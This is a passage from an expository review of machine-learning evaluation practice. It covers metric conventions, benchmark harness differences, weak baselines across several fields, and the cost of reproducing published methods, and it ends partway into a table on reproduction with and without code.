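$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Many papers apply *point adjustment* before computing the metric. If the detector raises at least one alarm during a fault, the adjustment counts every time step of that fault as detected. The rule is reasonable because an engineer needs only one alarm to go and check the pump. But it multiplies the number of correct alarms without changing the number of false ones.

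Suppose a record has 10,000 steps, and a single fault covers 500 of them. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm at a random 1% of steps produces about 100 alarms, and about five of them fall within the fault. The chance that no alarm falls within the fault is below 1%.

| Invented example | Correct | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step counted separately | 5 | 95 | 495 | 0.02 |
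| With point adjustment | 500 | 95 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Whole fault counted once | 1 | 95 | 0 | 0.02 |

The random detector's score of 0.91 would look excellent in a paper. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) shows that random scores could rival the best published detectors under point adjustment. The inflation depends on the length of the faults. If the same 500 abnormal steps formed 100 faults of five steps each, the random detector's adjusted score would be only about 0.08. Counting each fault once serves the engineer's purpose for the rule without rewarding random alarms. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the program adjusts a fault only if the detector has caught at least a set share of its steps.

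### Translation scores before and after a common tool

Language research has had the same problem, and in machine translation a shared program removed much of it. BLEU, the dominant metric in machine translation for many years, measures how many of a translation's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. The result depends on what counts as a word. Suppose the reference is "a low-price plan" and the system writes "a low-cost plan". If the scoring program splits text only at spaces, two of the three words match, or 67%. If it also splits at hyphens and counts the hyphen as a word, four of the five words in the same translation match, or 80%.

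*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points on BLEU's 100-point scale between commonly used set-ups, mainly because researchers processed the reference text differently. Post's tool, SacreBLEU, takes the system's plain output, processes the reference itself and prints a line recording the settings, so scores with the same settings line are comparable. The tool could not correct older scores, and it still offers options that change the result, so a score reported only as "BLEU" remains ambiguous.

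Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Two programs can report different perplexities for the same model even when they process the text identically. Each adds up the model's prediction losses and divides by the length of the text, but one may count length in words and the other in *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model reads. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a public collection of evaluation results, compares the two counts on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Using the same total loss for both counts, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and the older OPT-6.7B gets 10.86 and 12.29. OPT's perplexity is therefore about twice Llama's per token but 40% higher per word, because the two models cut text into tokens differently.

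### One exam, three ways to mark it

Language models are now tested mostly with large exams, which researchers run with software packages called evaluation harnesses. MMLU, one of the best-known exams, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, explained why in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

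Three programs scored MMLU in different ways. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM, a package from Stanford, checked only the most probable next token, so a model got no point if that token was some other word. The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and its text. The prompts also differed a little.

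| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | **63.6** | **63.7** | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | **52.7** |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked first on the leaderboard's version of the exam, which used the Harness, and third on the other two. HELM and the original code agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models that Hugging Face tested, so the differences among the three programs were not simply random. Compared with those two, the Harness gave strong models lower scores and weak models higher ones. Its maintainers have since changed their code to match the original.

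This fixed one mismatch, but developers kept using their own test methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes companies for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. The LFM2 developers use an internal scoring program, and *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) justifies this by noting that public harnesses can miss correct answers because of how the answers are formatted. The argument is reasonable, but a program that accepts more answer formats also makes a model look better than rivals scored by a stricter one.

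### Finding the answer in the text

Newer models usually write out their reasoning, and a program has to find the final answer in it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and scored the same responses with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%. Taking the number after GSM8K's final-answer marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found that one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the extraction rule changed.

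The limit on answer length also affects the score. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the same problems with a limit of 256 new tokens per answer, because the program cut off most responses. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%.

Verma also tested MMLU again, with 1,000 questions and another Qwen model. Three sensible set-ups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth scored 21.1%, which is below chance, because the program looked for the answer letter in a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it. This kind of scoring and reading the answer from the model's text differed by 56 points on the Qwen model, 12.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so no single correction would work for all three. These results are mostly from single runs. An attentive team would notice a score below chance, but the 12.6-point gap is more worrying because a score that much too low can still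 look plausible.

Extraction can distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares models before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems a program can check, mostly mathematics. The training also taught the models to put their final answers in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. On 500 school science questions, one model's score rose by 30.6 points when a public extraction program that reads only boxed answers was used. The gain on the same responses was 9.8 points with a program that also reads answers stated in plain text.

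Across four such pairs of models and three exams outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. An independent check, in which other language models read the responses, gave 77%. For these four pairs, the choice of marking program explains most of the apparent improvement in general knowledge. In a larger pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting.

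### The software that runs the model

Researchers also need an *inference engine*, a program that runs a trained model to generate text. Engines take different arithmetic shortcuts to gain speed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on four tests with five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Across the 20 pairs of model and test, the median gap between the best and worst program was 3.3 points.

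The models ranked in the same order as with the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, partly because they were far apart in ability. In the exception, two models within a few points of each other on a set of hard science questions swapped places.

For *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, the surrounding software, or harness, decides what information the model receives, which tools it can use and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test: 45.9% with a standard set of tools and 55.4% with the developer's own. The harness is part of the product people use, so the difference is not simply measurement error. But each score then describes the model and harness together, and the best harness for one model may not suit another.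 *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested three harnesses with seven models and found that none consistently performed best.

Typical gaps are smaller than these. *dQwen3.5* (2026) re-scored rival models with its own software and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, although results on two programming tests differed by roughly 13. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that its own software often ranked models in the same order as HELM even when the scores differed. In one exception, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item, Llama-2-7B scored 0.176 with the paper's software and 0.851 with HELM.

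Part of the reason may lie outside the scoring. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran the same test from HELM's own recipe, the program selected different product listings from those in the official records, because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. A typical difference of two or three points matters a great deal for papers that claim an improvement of that size, though not when one model is 20 points ahead.

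### How often do papers specify the metric?

Researchers in Vienna examined 32,209 benchmark results from 3,867 papers published up to June 2020, VentureBeat reported. Some papers gave an "AUC", or area under the curve, without saying which curve. If 5% of patients have a disease, random guessing scores about 0.5 on the ROC curve and about 0.05 on the precision-recall curve, so an AUC of 0.6 could be poor or impressive. Several papers also reported ROUGE, a metric for summaries, without saying which variant they had used. The survey does not establish how common these omissions are. For 77% of the datasets, researchers reported only one metric, so readers usually had no second figure to check against.

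A more recent collection by Batzner and colleagues holds more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. Averaged over the formats, 77% of records identify the metric, but only 23% give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and only 23% give the limit on answer length. Across all individual results, 98% omit the platform or engine that ran the model. Many of the records come from leaderboards, so these figures describe published results in general, not only papers.

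Pape and colleagues screened about 35,000 papers and, by Verma's account, found 9,018 that ran language models on the researchers' own machines. Of those that released no code, about 36% named the engine anywhere in the text. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) found that only 22.8% of harnesses can report the uncertainty of a score, so harness users cannot count on the software to warn them either.

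Even a parameter count may need a definition. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that published sizes for the forecasting model FITS ranged from 462 to 133,600 parameters on the same dataset. The papers used different forecast horizons, but in the original FITS code those horizons change the count by at most a factor of two. Some papers also count each complex-valued weight as one parameter and others as two, without stating which, but that explains only a factor of two.

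If a team publishes a model's raw outputs, others can compute any version of the metric without running the model again. Lyu compared extraction programs this way. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none of the claims came with the individual answers from the tests it relied on.

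## Do reported improvements hold when all methods are tested the same way?

Researchers who propose a new method often copy some of the results they compare it with from earlier papers. Copying saves computing time, and it does no harm if the earlier teams used the same data, split, metric and tuning effort. If they didn't, readers may credit the new method with an advantage that came from differences in testing.

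Several teams have checked published improvements by comparing new and old methods. Some keep each paper's original protocol and add well-tuned older methods, which tests that paper's claim. Others run every method under one common protocol, which lets them rank the methods but not reproduce any paper's exact results.

### How a results table can show progress that did not happen

Suppose Oak, Pine, Rowan and Willow are four methods for the same task, published in that order, and that a higher score is better. With default settings, they would score 50, 51, 50 and 52. For any of them, careful tuning adds 10 points, building on a newer network adds 6, and reporting the highest test score seen during training adds 3. Pine's team ran Oak with its default settings, and each later team copied its predecessors' figures. No team included Moss, an older and simpler method, in its comparisons.

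| Invented example | Published score | How the authors got it | Score in a common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 50 | Default settings | 66 |
| Pine | 61 | Tuned | 67 |
| Rowan | 66 | Tuned, newer network | 66 |
| Willow | **71** | Tuned, newer network, highest test score | 68 |
| Moss | None | Nobody ran it | **69** |

The best reported score has risen by 21 points, or 42%, and none of the reported numbers is false. In the common test, where every method is tuned and uses the newer network and none uses the test data, the scores of the four published methods span two points. Rowan scores slightly lower than Pine, and the simple method that nobody had run scores highest.

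Weak baselines also carry over from one paper to the next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) report that teams developing neural networks sometimes compare them only with other neural networks. If the earlier network never beat a strong simple method, a new network can outperform the earlier one and still do worse than the simple method.

### Image similarity, 2006 to 2019

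All three of the invented advantages have counterparts in deep metric learning, which trains networks to place images of the same kind close together, as in image search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found many papers that claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. Some of the low figures for the older rules seem to come from a 2016 paper whose program would have learned from only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. Most later papers repeated the low figures instead of rerunning the old rules.

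Papers also compared methods built on different networks. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, GoogleNet ranks an image of the right species first for 41.1% of queries before any metric learning, and ResNet50 does so for 48.7%. One widely cited 2017 paper compared its ResNet50 results with those of methods built on GoogleNet. Most papers had no validation data, so they tuned their methods on the test set.

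Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods using the same network. They gave each method 50 rounds of tuning on validation data and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the nearest image was in the same class as the query.

| | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
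| Triplet loss, 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Contrastive loss, 2006 | **68.1** | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| CosFace, 2018 | 67.3 | **85.5** | 75.8 |
| ArcFace, 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | **76.2** |

When Musgrave and colleagues retested metric-learning methods, one of the oldest had the best score on the bird dataset. On the other two datasets, the newer methods scored three to four points higher, well beyond the variation between runs. There had been some progress, but far less than the papers claimed. Metric-learning papers had also consistently left face-recognition methods such as CosFace and ArcFace out of their comparisons. The ranking also depends on the retest's setup. When the team used batches of 256 images instead of 32 on the bird data, FastAP, one of the weaker methods, caught up with the rest.

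### Network pruning in 2020

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered results from 81 papers to find out which technique works best, and concluded that they could not tell from the published results. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers, so most pairs of methods had no published results on the same combination.

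Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks with a common program, ShrinkBench. One experiment shows why comparing pruning results across papers is unsafe. The team trained two copies of the same network, A and B, with different learning rates. They pruned each copy in two ways, removing the smallest parameters across the whole network ("global") or within each layer ("layerwise"). Layerwise pruning never beat global pruning on the same copy, but layerwise pruning of copy B looked better than global pruning of copy A. This was true even when the team measured only the change in accuracy from the unpruned network, which most pruning papers report to correct for different starting networks.

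On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, global pruning was more accurate for a given model size, but layerwise pruning was more accurate for a given theoretical speed-up.

The review casts doubt only on the rankings of pruning methods. Many of the 81 papers confirm that pruning can shrink networks considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat random pruning when researchers remove a large share of the parameters.

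### Recommender systems, 2019 to 2026

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues collected 18 neural recommenders published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. For each of the seven, they kept the original data, split and metrics and added simple methods such as UserKNN and ItemKNN, each tuned with 35 trials. They ran the neural methods with the settings the original papers reported as best. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

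The table shows by how much CMN, a neural method from 2018, was beaten in a retest. It gives the share of users whose held-back item appeared among the first five suggestions. RP³β is a simple method that follows random steps between users and the items they chose.

| | CiteULike-a (research papers) | Pinterest | Epinions (product reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.180 | 0.167 | **0.543** |
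| UserKNN | 0.821 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| ItemKNN | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| RP³β | **0.823** | **0.702** | 0.351 |
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

On the first two datasets, the simple methods lead by only about 2%, so the retest removes CMN's advantage but doesn't show that CMN is a poor recommender. On Epinions, CMN beats every other personalised method, but recommending the same popular products to everyone beats CMN by a wide margin. The CMN paper did not include that comparison, and it tested ItemKNN without a setting that reduces the weight of items with few users in common.

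*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended an earlier study to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible, and added older methods that also learn from data, such as matrix factorisation, to the comparison. Only one of the 12 neural methods was clearly better than all the non-neural ones, and only on one dataset.

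Later retests of newer types of recommenders gave similar results. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined methods that try to infer a user's purpose, such as browsing or comparing products. They got the code from five of 13 papers to run, and each of those five models performed worse than at least one traditional method.

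Shehzad and colleagues also show how weak baselines arise. The paper on DGCF, one of the five, reused "optimal" settings for three rival methods from an earlier paper by the same team, which had fixed the embedding size (the number of values that describe each user or item) without tuning it. The data for another method, KGIN, included listening records from the music service Last.fm in which leakage between training and test data affected 17,290 of 23,566 users. After they rebuilt the split, several traditional methods beat KGIN.

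The latest dispute concerns diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) re-ran diffusion recommenders from SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. According to the study's 2026 publication record, well-tuned simpler methods consistently scored higher than even the results reported in the original papers.

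*Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It tests 14 diffusion recommenders in one framework and reports "strong potential". But it includes only one or two non-diffusion baselines for each type of task, and none are nearest-neighbour methods or the simple linear models that did well in the earlier retests. Without those baselines, the framework can compare diffusion recommenders with one another but cannot resolve Benigni and colleagues' objection.

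### Fluid equations in 2024

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure or flow speed change over space and time. Standard numerical programs for solving them can be slow, so many researchers train neural networks to give approximate answers faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of the two approaches on fluid-related equations. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the numerical programs.

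McGreivy and Hakim checked whether 76 papers followed two rules for fair comparison. The first is to compare speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal running time. A standard program can run much faster if it only has to be roughly right, so a neural network with an error of 1% should be compared with a standard program whose error is also about 1%, not 0.001%. The second rule is to use a standard method that is efficient for the equation being solved. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 made fair comparisons, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a rule, they counted the rule as met. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

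They then repeated ten of the results, mostly from highly cited papers, with a stronger standard method. The standard method did better in seven. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Published claim for the neural network | Against the stronger standard method |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster (two papers) | 7 times faster |
| Needs 4–8 times fewer unknowns | Needs 2–4 times fewer |
| 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
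| 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

Three of the gains remained but were smaller, and a program that runs seven times faster could still be useful. It saves time overall only if people use it enough to make up for the time spent generating the training data and training the network, which these speed comparisons leave out.

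Papers also tend to mention speed only when the result is good. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with a random sample of 60 on physics-informed neural networks, which are popular but known to be slower than standard programs at this task. Of the 76 papers, 80% gave the relative speed in the abstract. Only 8% of the papers on physics-informed networks did so, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. This is strong evidence that unfavourable comparisons go unreported, though McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that it is not proof. Their search covers only fluid-related equations and ends in 2023, so the 79% figure may not hold for other kinds of scientific simulation or for newer solvers.

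### Forecasting, 2022 to 2026

The dispute over Transformers in forecasting began with a difference in how the rival models made their predictions. In the Transformer papers, the other baselines predicted one step ahead, used that forecast as input for the next step, and so accumulated errors over a long horizon. The Transformers predicted the whole horizon at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this explained much of the reported gain, and they built the simplest possible model that also predicts everything at once:

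$$\hat{X}_i = W X_i$$

Here $X_i$ holds the past values of one variable, $\hat{X}_i$ its forecast values, and $W$ a table of weights learned from the training data. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past values, and all variables share the same weights. DLinear is a variant that first separates the trend from the rest of the series.

The team compared these linear models with five Transformers on nine datasets. In most cases the linear models' error was 20% to 50% below that of FEDformer, the best of the Transformers. On the Electricity data, their error at a 96-hour horizon was 0.140, against 0.193 for FEDformer. On Exchange, even repeating the last observed value beat every Transformer (0.081 against 0.148 for FEDformer at 96 days). On ETTh1, FEDformer did about as well as the linear models at the shortest horizon. Abdelmalak and colleagues say the linear models had a longer input window,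 which may explain part of the overall gap.

Papers had also stopped comparing against much older methods. Qiu and colleagues point out that the papers on PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer included neither linear regression nor vector autoregression (VAR), a classical statistical method that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, TFB, includes both. The table gives errors on three TFB datasets. NLinear is another of the linear models by Zeng and colleagues.

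| | NASDAQ (shares) | Wind (energy) | ILI (influenza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | **0.462** | 0.620 | 1.012 |
| Linear regression | 0.616 | **0.583** | 4.856 |
| NLinear | 0.522 | 0.640 | 0.919 |
| PatchTST | 0.567 | 0.652 | **0.835** |
| FEDformer | 0.547 | 0.697 | 1.020 |
| Crossformer | 0.745 | 0.590 | 1.096 |

VAR beats the best recent model on the stock data by about 11%. Linear regression comes first on the wind data, but only 1% ahead of Crossformer, and its error on the influenza data is almost six times PatchTST's. The old methods are not better in general, but an author who leaves them out cannot know on which datasets they would have been more accurate. In the full benchmark of 14 methods on 25 multivariate datasets, Transformers do better than linear models where the data have strong seasonality or non-linear patterns.

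Newer Transformers have closed much of the gap with simpler models. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (Sun, Wu and Boning, 2025) compares its own small conventional network with iTransformer and with DUET, which also uses attention. Over seven datasets and four horizons, with ten runs each, the simple network had the lowest error in 19 of 28 cases. On average, DUET's error was 1.1% higher and iTransformer's was 10.1% higher. But iTransformer had the lowest error at three of the four horizons on Traffic, which has 862 variables.

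Sun and colleagues chose the look-back window for all three models by its score on the test set, to match a common practice that they criticise. The errors are therefore probably too low for every model, and the 1.1% gap is small enough that a cleaner procedure might change some of the wins. A 2026 study by Brigato and colleagues also gives reason for doubt, since it found no consistent winner among tuned forecasters. Current Transformers can compete with simple models, but they have not yet shown a general advantage on these datasets.

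### Claims that held up

Some recent retests support the original paper. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) repeated an experiment that identifies malicious software from the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. It reports that all three of its runs exceeded the original accuracy, with variation below half a percentage point. It also reproduced an unusual pattern in the original results: one type of input became less useful as the sequences grew longer. This match makes it unlikely that the retest reached a similar score in a different way. The original team had released both data and code.

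A claim can also hold on new data when the original results do not fully replicate. *Automatic Classification of User Requirements from Online Feedback* (2025) repeated a study that trained models to recognise feature requests in users' comments. Results on the original data matched for some models and tasks but not others. On a new dataset, the original deep-learning models still worked well, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, did not beat them. For someone choosing a method, this result on new data is more useful than an exact match on the original data would have been.

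In recommendation, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reproduced a method that describes each user's tastes in ordinary language and recommends items from that description. The method also improved when given fuller descriptions of the items. The official repository contained no code for two of the rival methods in the original comparison, so the retest could not check them in the same way. The retest therefore supports the method but does not confirm its claimed lead over those two.

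Retests of several methods at once often give mixed results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran five ways of training language models to make fewer false statements. Three followed the trend in their original papers, but none of the five fully matched its published results. One method made biographies more accurate, as claimed, but the retest did not support the claim that it did so without making the model less helpful. Whether this counts as a confirmation depends on whether helpfulness matters to the reader, as it might to a company that runs a chatbot.

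### Retesters also make choices

The studies in this section are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often claimed improvements fail across machine learning. Researchers usually audit a field because they already suspect a problem, and Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach open their 2019 paper with earlier signs of weak baselines in related fields. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach also co-wrote all four critical recommender retests. They chose papers within the field by fixed rules on topic, venue and year, rather than picking easy targets. But the four studies share methods and many baselines, so they are less independent than studies by four separate teams would be.

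Retests also tend to resemble one another. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveys reproducibility papers published since RecSys set up a special track for them in 2020. It finds that they rely on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and protocols, and often add new models or measures instead of strictly repeating the original experiment. If a new method does best on data that retesters seldom use, several retests could miss its advantage.

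The result also depends on what counts as beating a method. If a new method and five simple ones are equally good, and chance alone decides their order in each test, at least one simple method will finish ahead of the new one in five tests out of six on average. Across seven papers, that gives about six defeats, the number that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in 2019. Their result is therefore good evidence against the original papers' claim that the neural methods were better, but it doesn't establish that the neural methods were worse.

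Tuning can favour either the baselines or the new methods. In the 2019 study, the baselines were newly tuned for each dataset, while the neural methods kept their published settings. That is reasonable if the original authors had searched thoroughly on the same data. It favours the new method if they had tuned on the test set, and the baselines if their search was careless or the paper reports the settings wrongly.

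DGCF's score depended heavily on its settings. The DGCF paper reports 0.179 on the Gowalla check-in data, measured as the share of a user's held-back places that appear among the first 20 suggestions. Shehzad and colleagues got 0.133 with the released code and settings. With better settings found by another team, mainly a larger batch size, the method reached 0.173. RP³β still scored higher, at 0.183, but its lead shrank from 38% to 6%. If Shehzad and colleagues had stopped after the first run, readers would have concluded that the published result was badly wrong, when most of the gap came from the settings.

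Even simple baselines can score differently depending on the software. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) cites evidence that the recommender libraries Elliot, RecBole and Cornac can give significantly different results for the same method with matched settings, including for ItemKNN and a plain list of popular items. Differences caused by the libraries' defaults are sometimes larger than the improvements that papers claim. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites similar findings by Hidasi and Czapp, who compared third-party versions of one baseline. A retest in a single library may therefore reverse a small gain just because of the library used.

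Large gaps are harder to attribute to differences in testing. No plausible difference between libraries would turn a solver that is ten times slower into one that is 1,000 times faster. A margin of 2%, like that between CMN and the simple recommenders, could disappear with another round of tuning, which a retester may lack the resources to do. One of the language-model runs that did not show the published gains used a tenth of the original training budget, and the team says the result reflects the smaller budget and is not evidence against the method.

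## What does it cost to reproduce a published method, and how much does released code save?

Anyone who wants to compare a new method with an older one first has to get the older one to run. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues managed this for only seven of 18 neural recommenders. Reproducing a method takes skilled work and computing time, and released code mostly reduces the skilled work.

### From the paper to a matching number

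Reproducing a method starts with finding out what the original team did. Papers leave out settings, so readers have to guess them or look for them in appendices, cited papers and code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies and found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12. Even small omissions can greatly change a result. In *ReproBridge* (2026), Wang, Meng and colleagues describe a paper that reports a distance between formulas without stating how to combine four such distances into one figure. An AI agent added them up and got 60, but the intended figure was their average, 15.

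The reproducer then has to rebuild the software environment, with the right version of every library, on a machine that may differ from the original team's. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent produced none of the six required results because it could not install a compatible set of image-processing libraries for its graphics processors. Once someone had worked out the installation steps, a later agent used them to run the paper's code unchanged for all six.

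A team may be unable to reproduce a study because it cannot get the right data. Gundersen and colleagues started with 30 studies and dropped eight because they needed data or hardware that the team could not realistically get. In five of the remaining studies, the dataset they found online did not match the one in the paper, and they reproduced none of those five. Preparing the data is another obstacle. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that re-ran the analyses of 64 journal articles. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

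Without released code, researchers have to write the method from the paper's description, and even released code may need repair. In one paper on shrinking neural networks, the released program gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that ran the program unchanged measured a loss of 8.898 for one network, compared with the 2.303 reported in the paper. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288.

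A reproducer who only wants the published number can use the published settings, if the paper gives them. To use the method as a baseline on other data, a team has to tune it, and the computing required rises quickly. With the budget that Abdelmalak and colleagues used for forecasting models, 20 tuning trials and five final runs, a team trains each baseline 25 times per dataset and horizon, or 700 times across seven datasets and four horizons. The amount of computing is also often hard to predict. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know how much computing one experiment from each of 100 papers would take, and could read the figure directly from only 20 of them.

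Finally, the reproducer has to decide whether the new number matches the old one. Training involves chance, so an exact match is too strict. Wang and colleagues had five people run each experiment separately, and accepted a result if it fell within

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left\{2.78\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right\}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the five scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The factor 2.78 makes this a 95% range for one further run, and the second term allows at least 1% either way. If the five scores were 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, then $s$ is about 1.58 and the range is 80 ± 4.8. A published score of 76 or 84 would count as reproduced, so a match of this kind cannot confirm that the method beats a rival by two points.

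### How missing standards multiply the work

Suppose that $N$ papers on the same task each compare a new method with $K$ older ones. If every paper has its own protocol, nobody can reuse an earlier score, and the field performs $N \times K$ reruns. Let $a$ be the hours of work it takes to get an older method running and $b$ the hours it takes to tune, train and score it under a given protocol. Then the total is

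$$NK(a+b)$$

Under a shared protocol, one team runs each older method once and everyone else cites the score, so the total is $K(a+b)$. Later papers can also cite each new paper's score without rerunning its method. Released code that works reduces $a$ but not $b$, because someone still has to run the method under the new protocol.

The table uses invented figures: 50 papers, eight baselines each, 30 hours to get a method running without released code, five hours with it, and ten hours to tune and score the method.

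| Invented example | Reruns | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate protocols, no code | 400 | 16,000 |
| Separate protocols, working code | 400 | 6,000 |
| Shared protocol, no code | 8 | 320 |

Released code saves almost two thirds of the work here, and a shared protocol saves 98%. Even if three teams independently ran every baseline as a check, the shared protocol would take only 960 hours. The totals leave out the work of hosting and maintaining the benchmark.

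In practice the saving is smaller, because researchers do not spend the full 16,000 hours. A laboratory that writes several papers can reuse its own set-up, and many authors copy old scores or leave comparisons out, as Blalock and colleagues found for pruning. Missing standards therefore lead to both wasted work and comparisons that are never made.

### What human reproducers have managed

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, spent about eight years implementing published methods from scratch for a software library. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), he reports that he reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%. He excluded papers by people he knew and any attempt in which he had looked at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held.

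Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones were associated with successful reproduction. Papers that stated their hyperparameters were easier to reproduce, as were papers that he found easy to read and papers with fewer equations per page. Papers with detailed pseudocode were no easier to reproduce than papers with none, as long as the text explained the method clearly.

Raff wrote to 50 authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Some of this gap may arise because authors who still remember the work and have kept the files are more likely to reply, and probably also wrote better descriptions. But the failures also suggest that the papers often left out details only the authors knew.

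In a later analysis (2021), Raff studied how long the implementations took. He had only a minimum time for attempts he never finished, and leaving them out would make implementation look faster than it is. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) cites the analysis as an example of research that adjusts for such incomplete data.

The 63.5% reproduction rate comes from one person, Raff, who failed with every Bayesian and fairness paper he tried but does not conclude that those fields are irreproducible. He considers his rate a lower bound, because specialists would succeed where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think it is probably too high, because he chose papers relevant to his library and got better at similar methods as he went. Both can be right about different groups of papers, so the figure is a poor estimate for the whole field.

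#### With and without code

Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. After exclusions, 22 studies remained, seven with public code and data and 15 with public data only. The team spent at most 40 hours on each study and did not contact the authors. They counted a result as reproduced if it was identical to the original or supported the same conclusion.

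| | Studies | All finished experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
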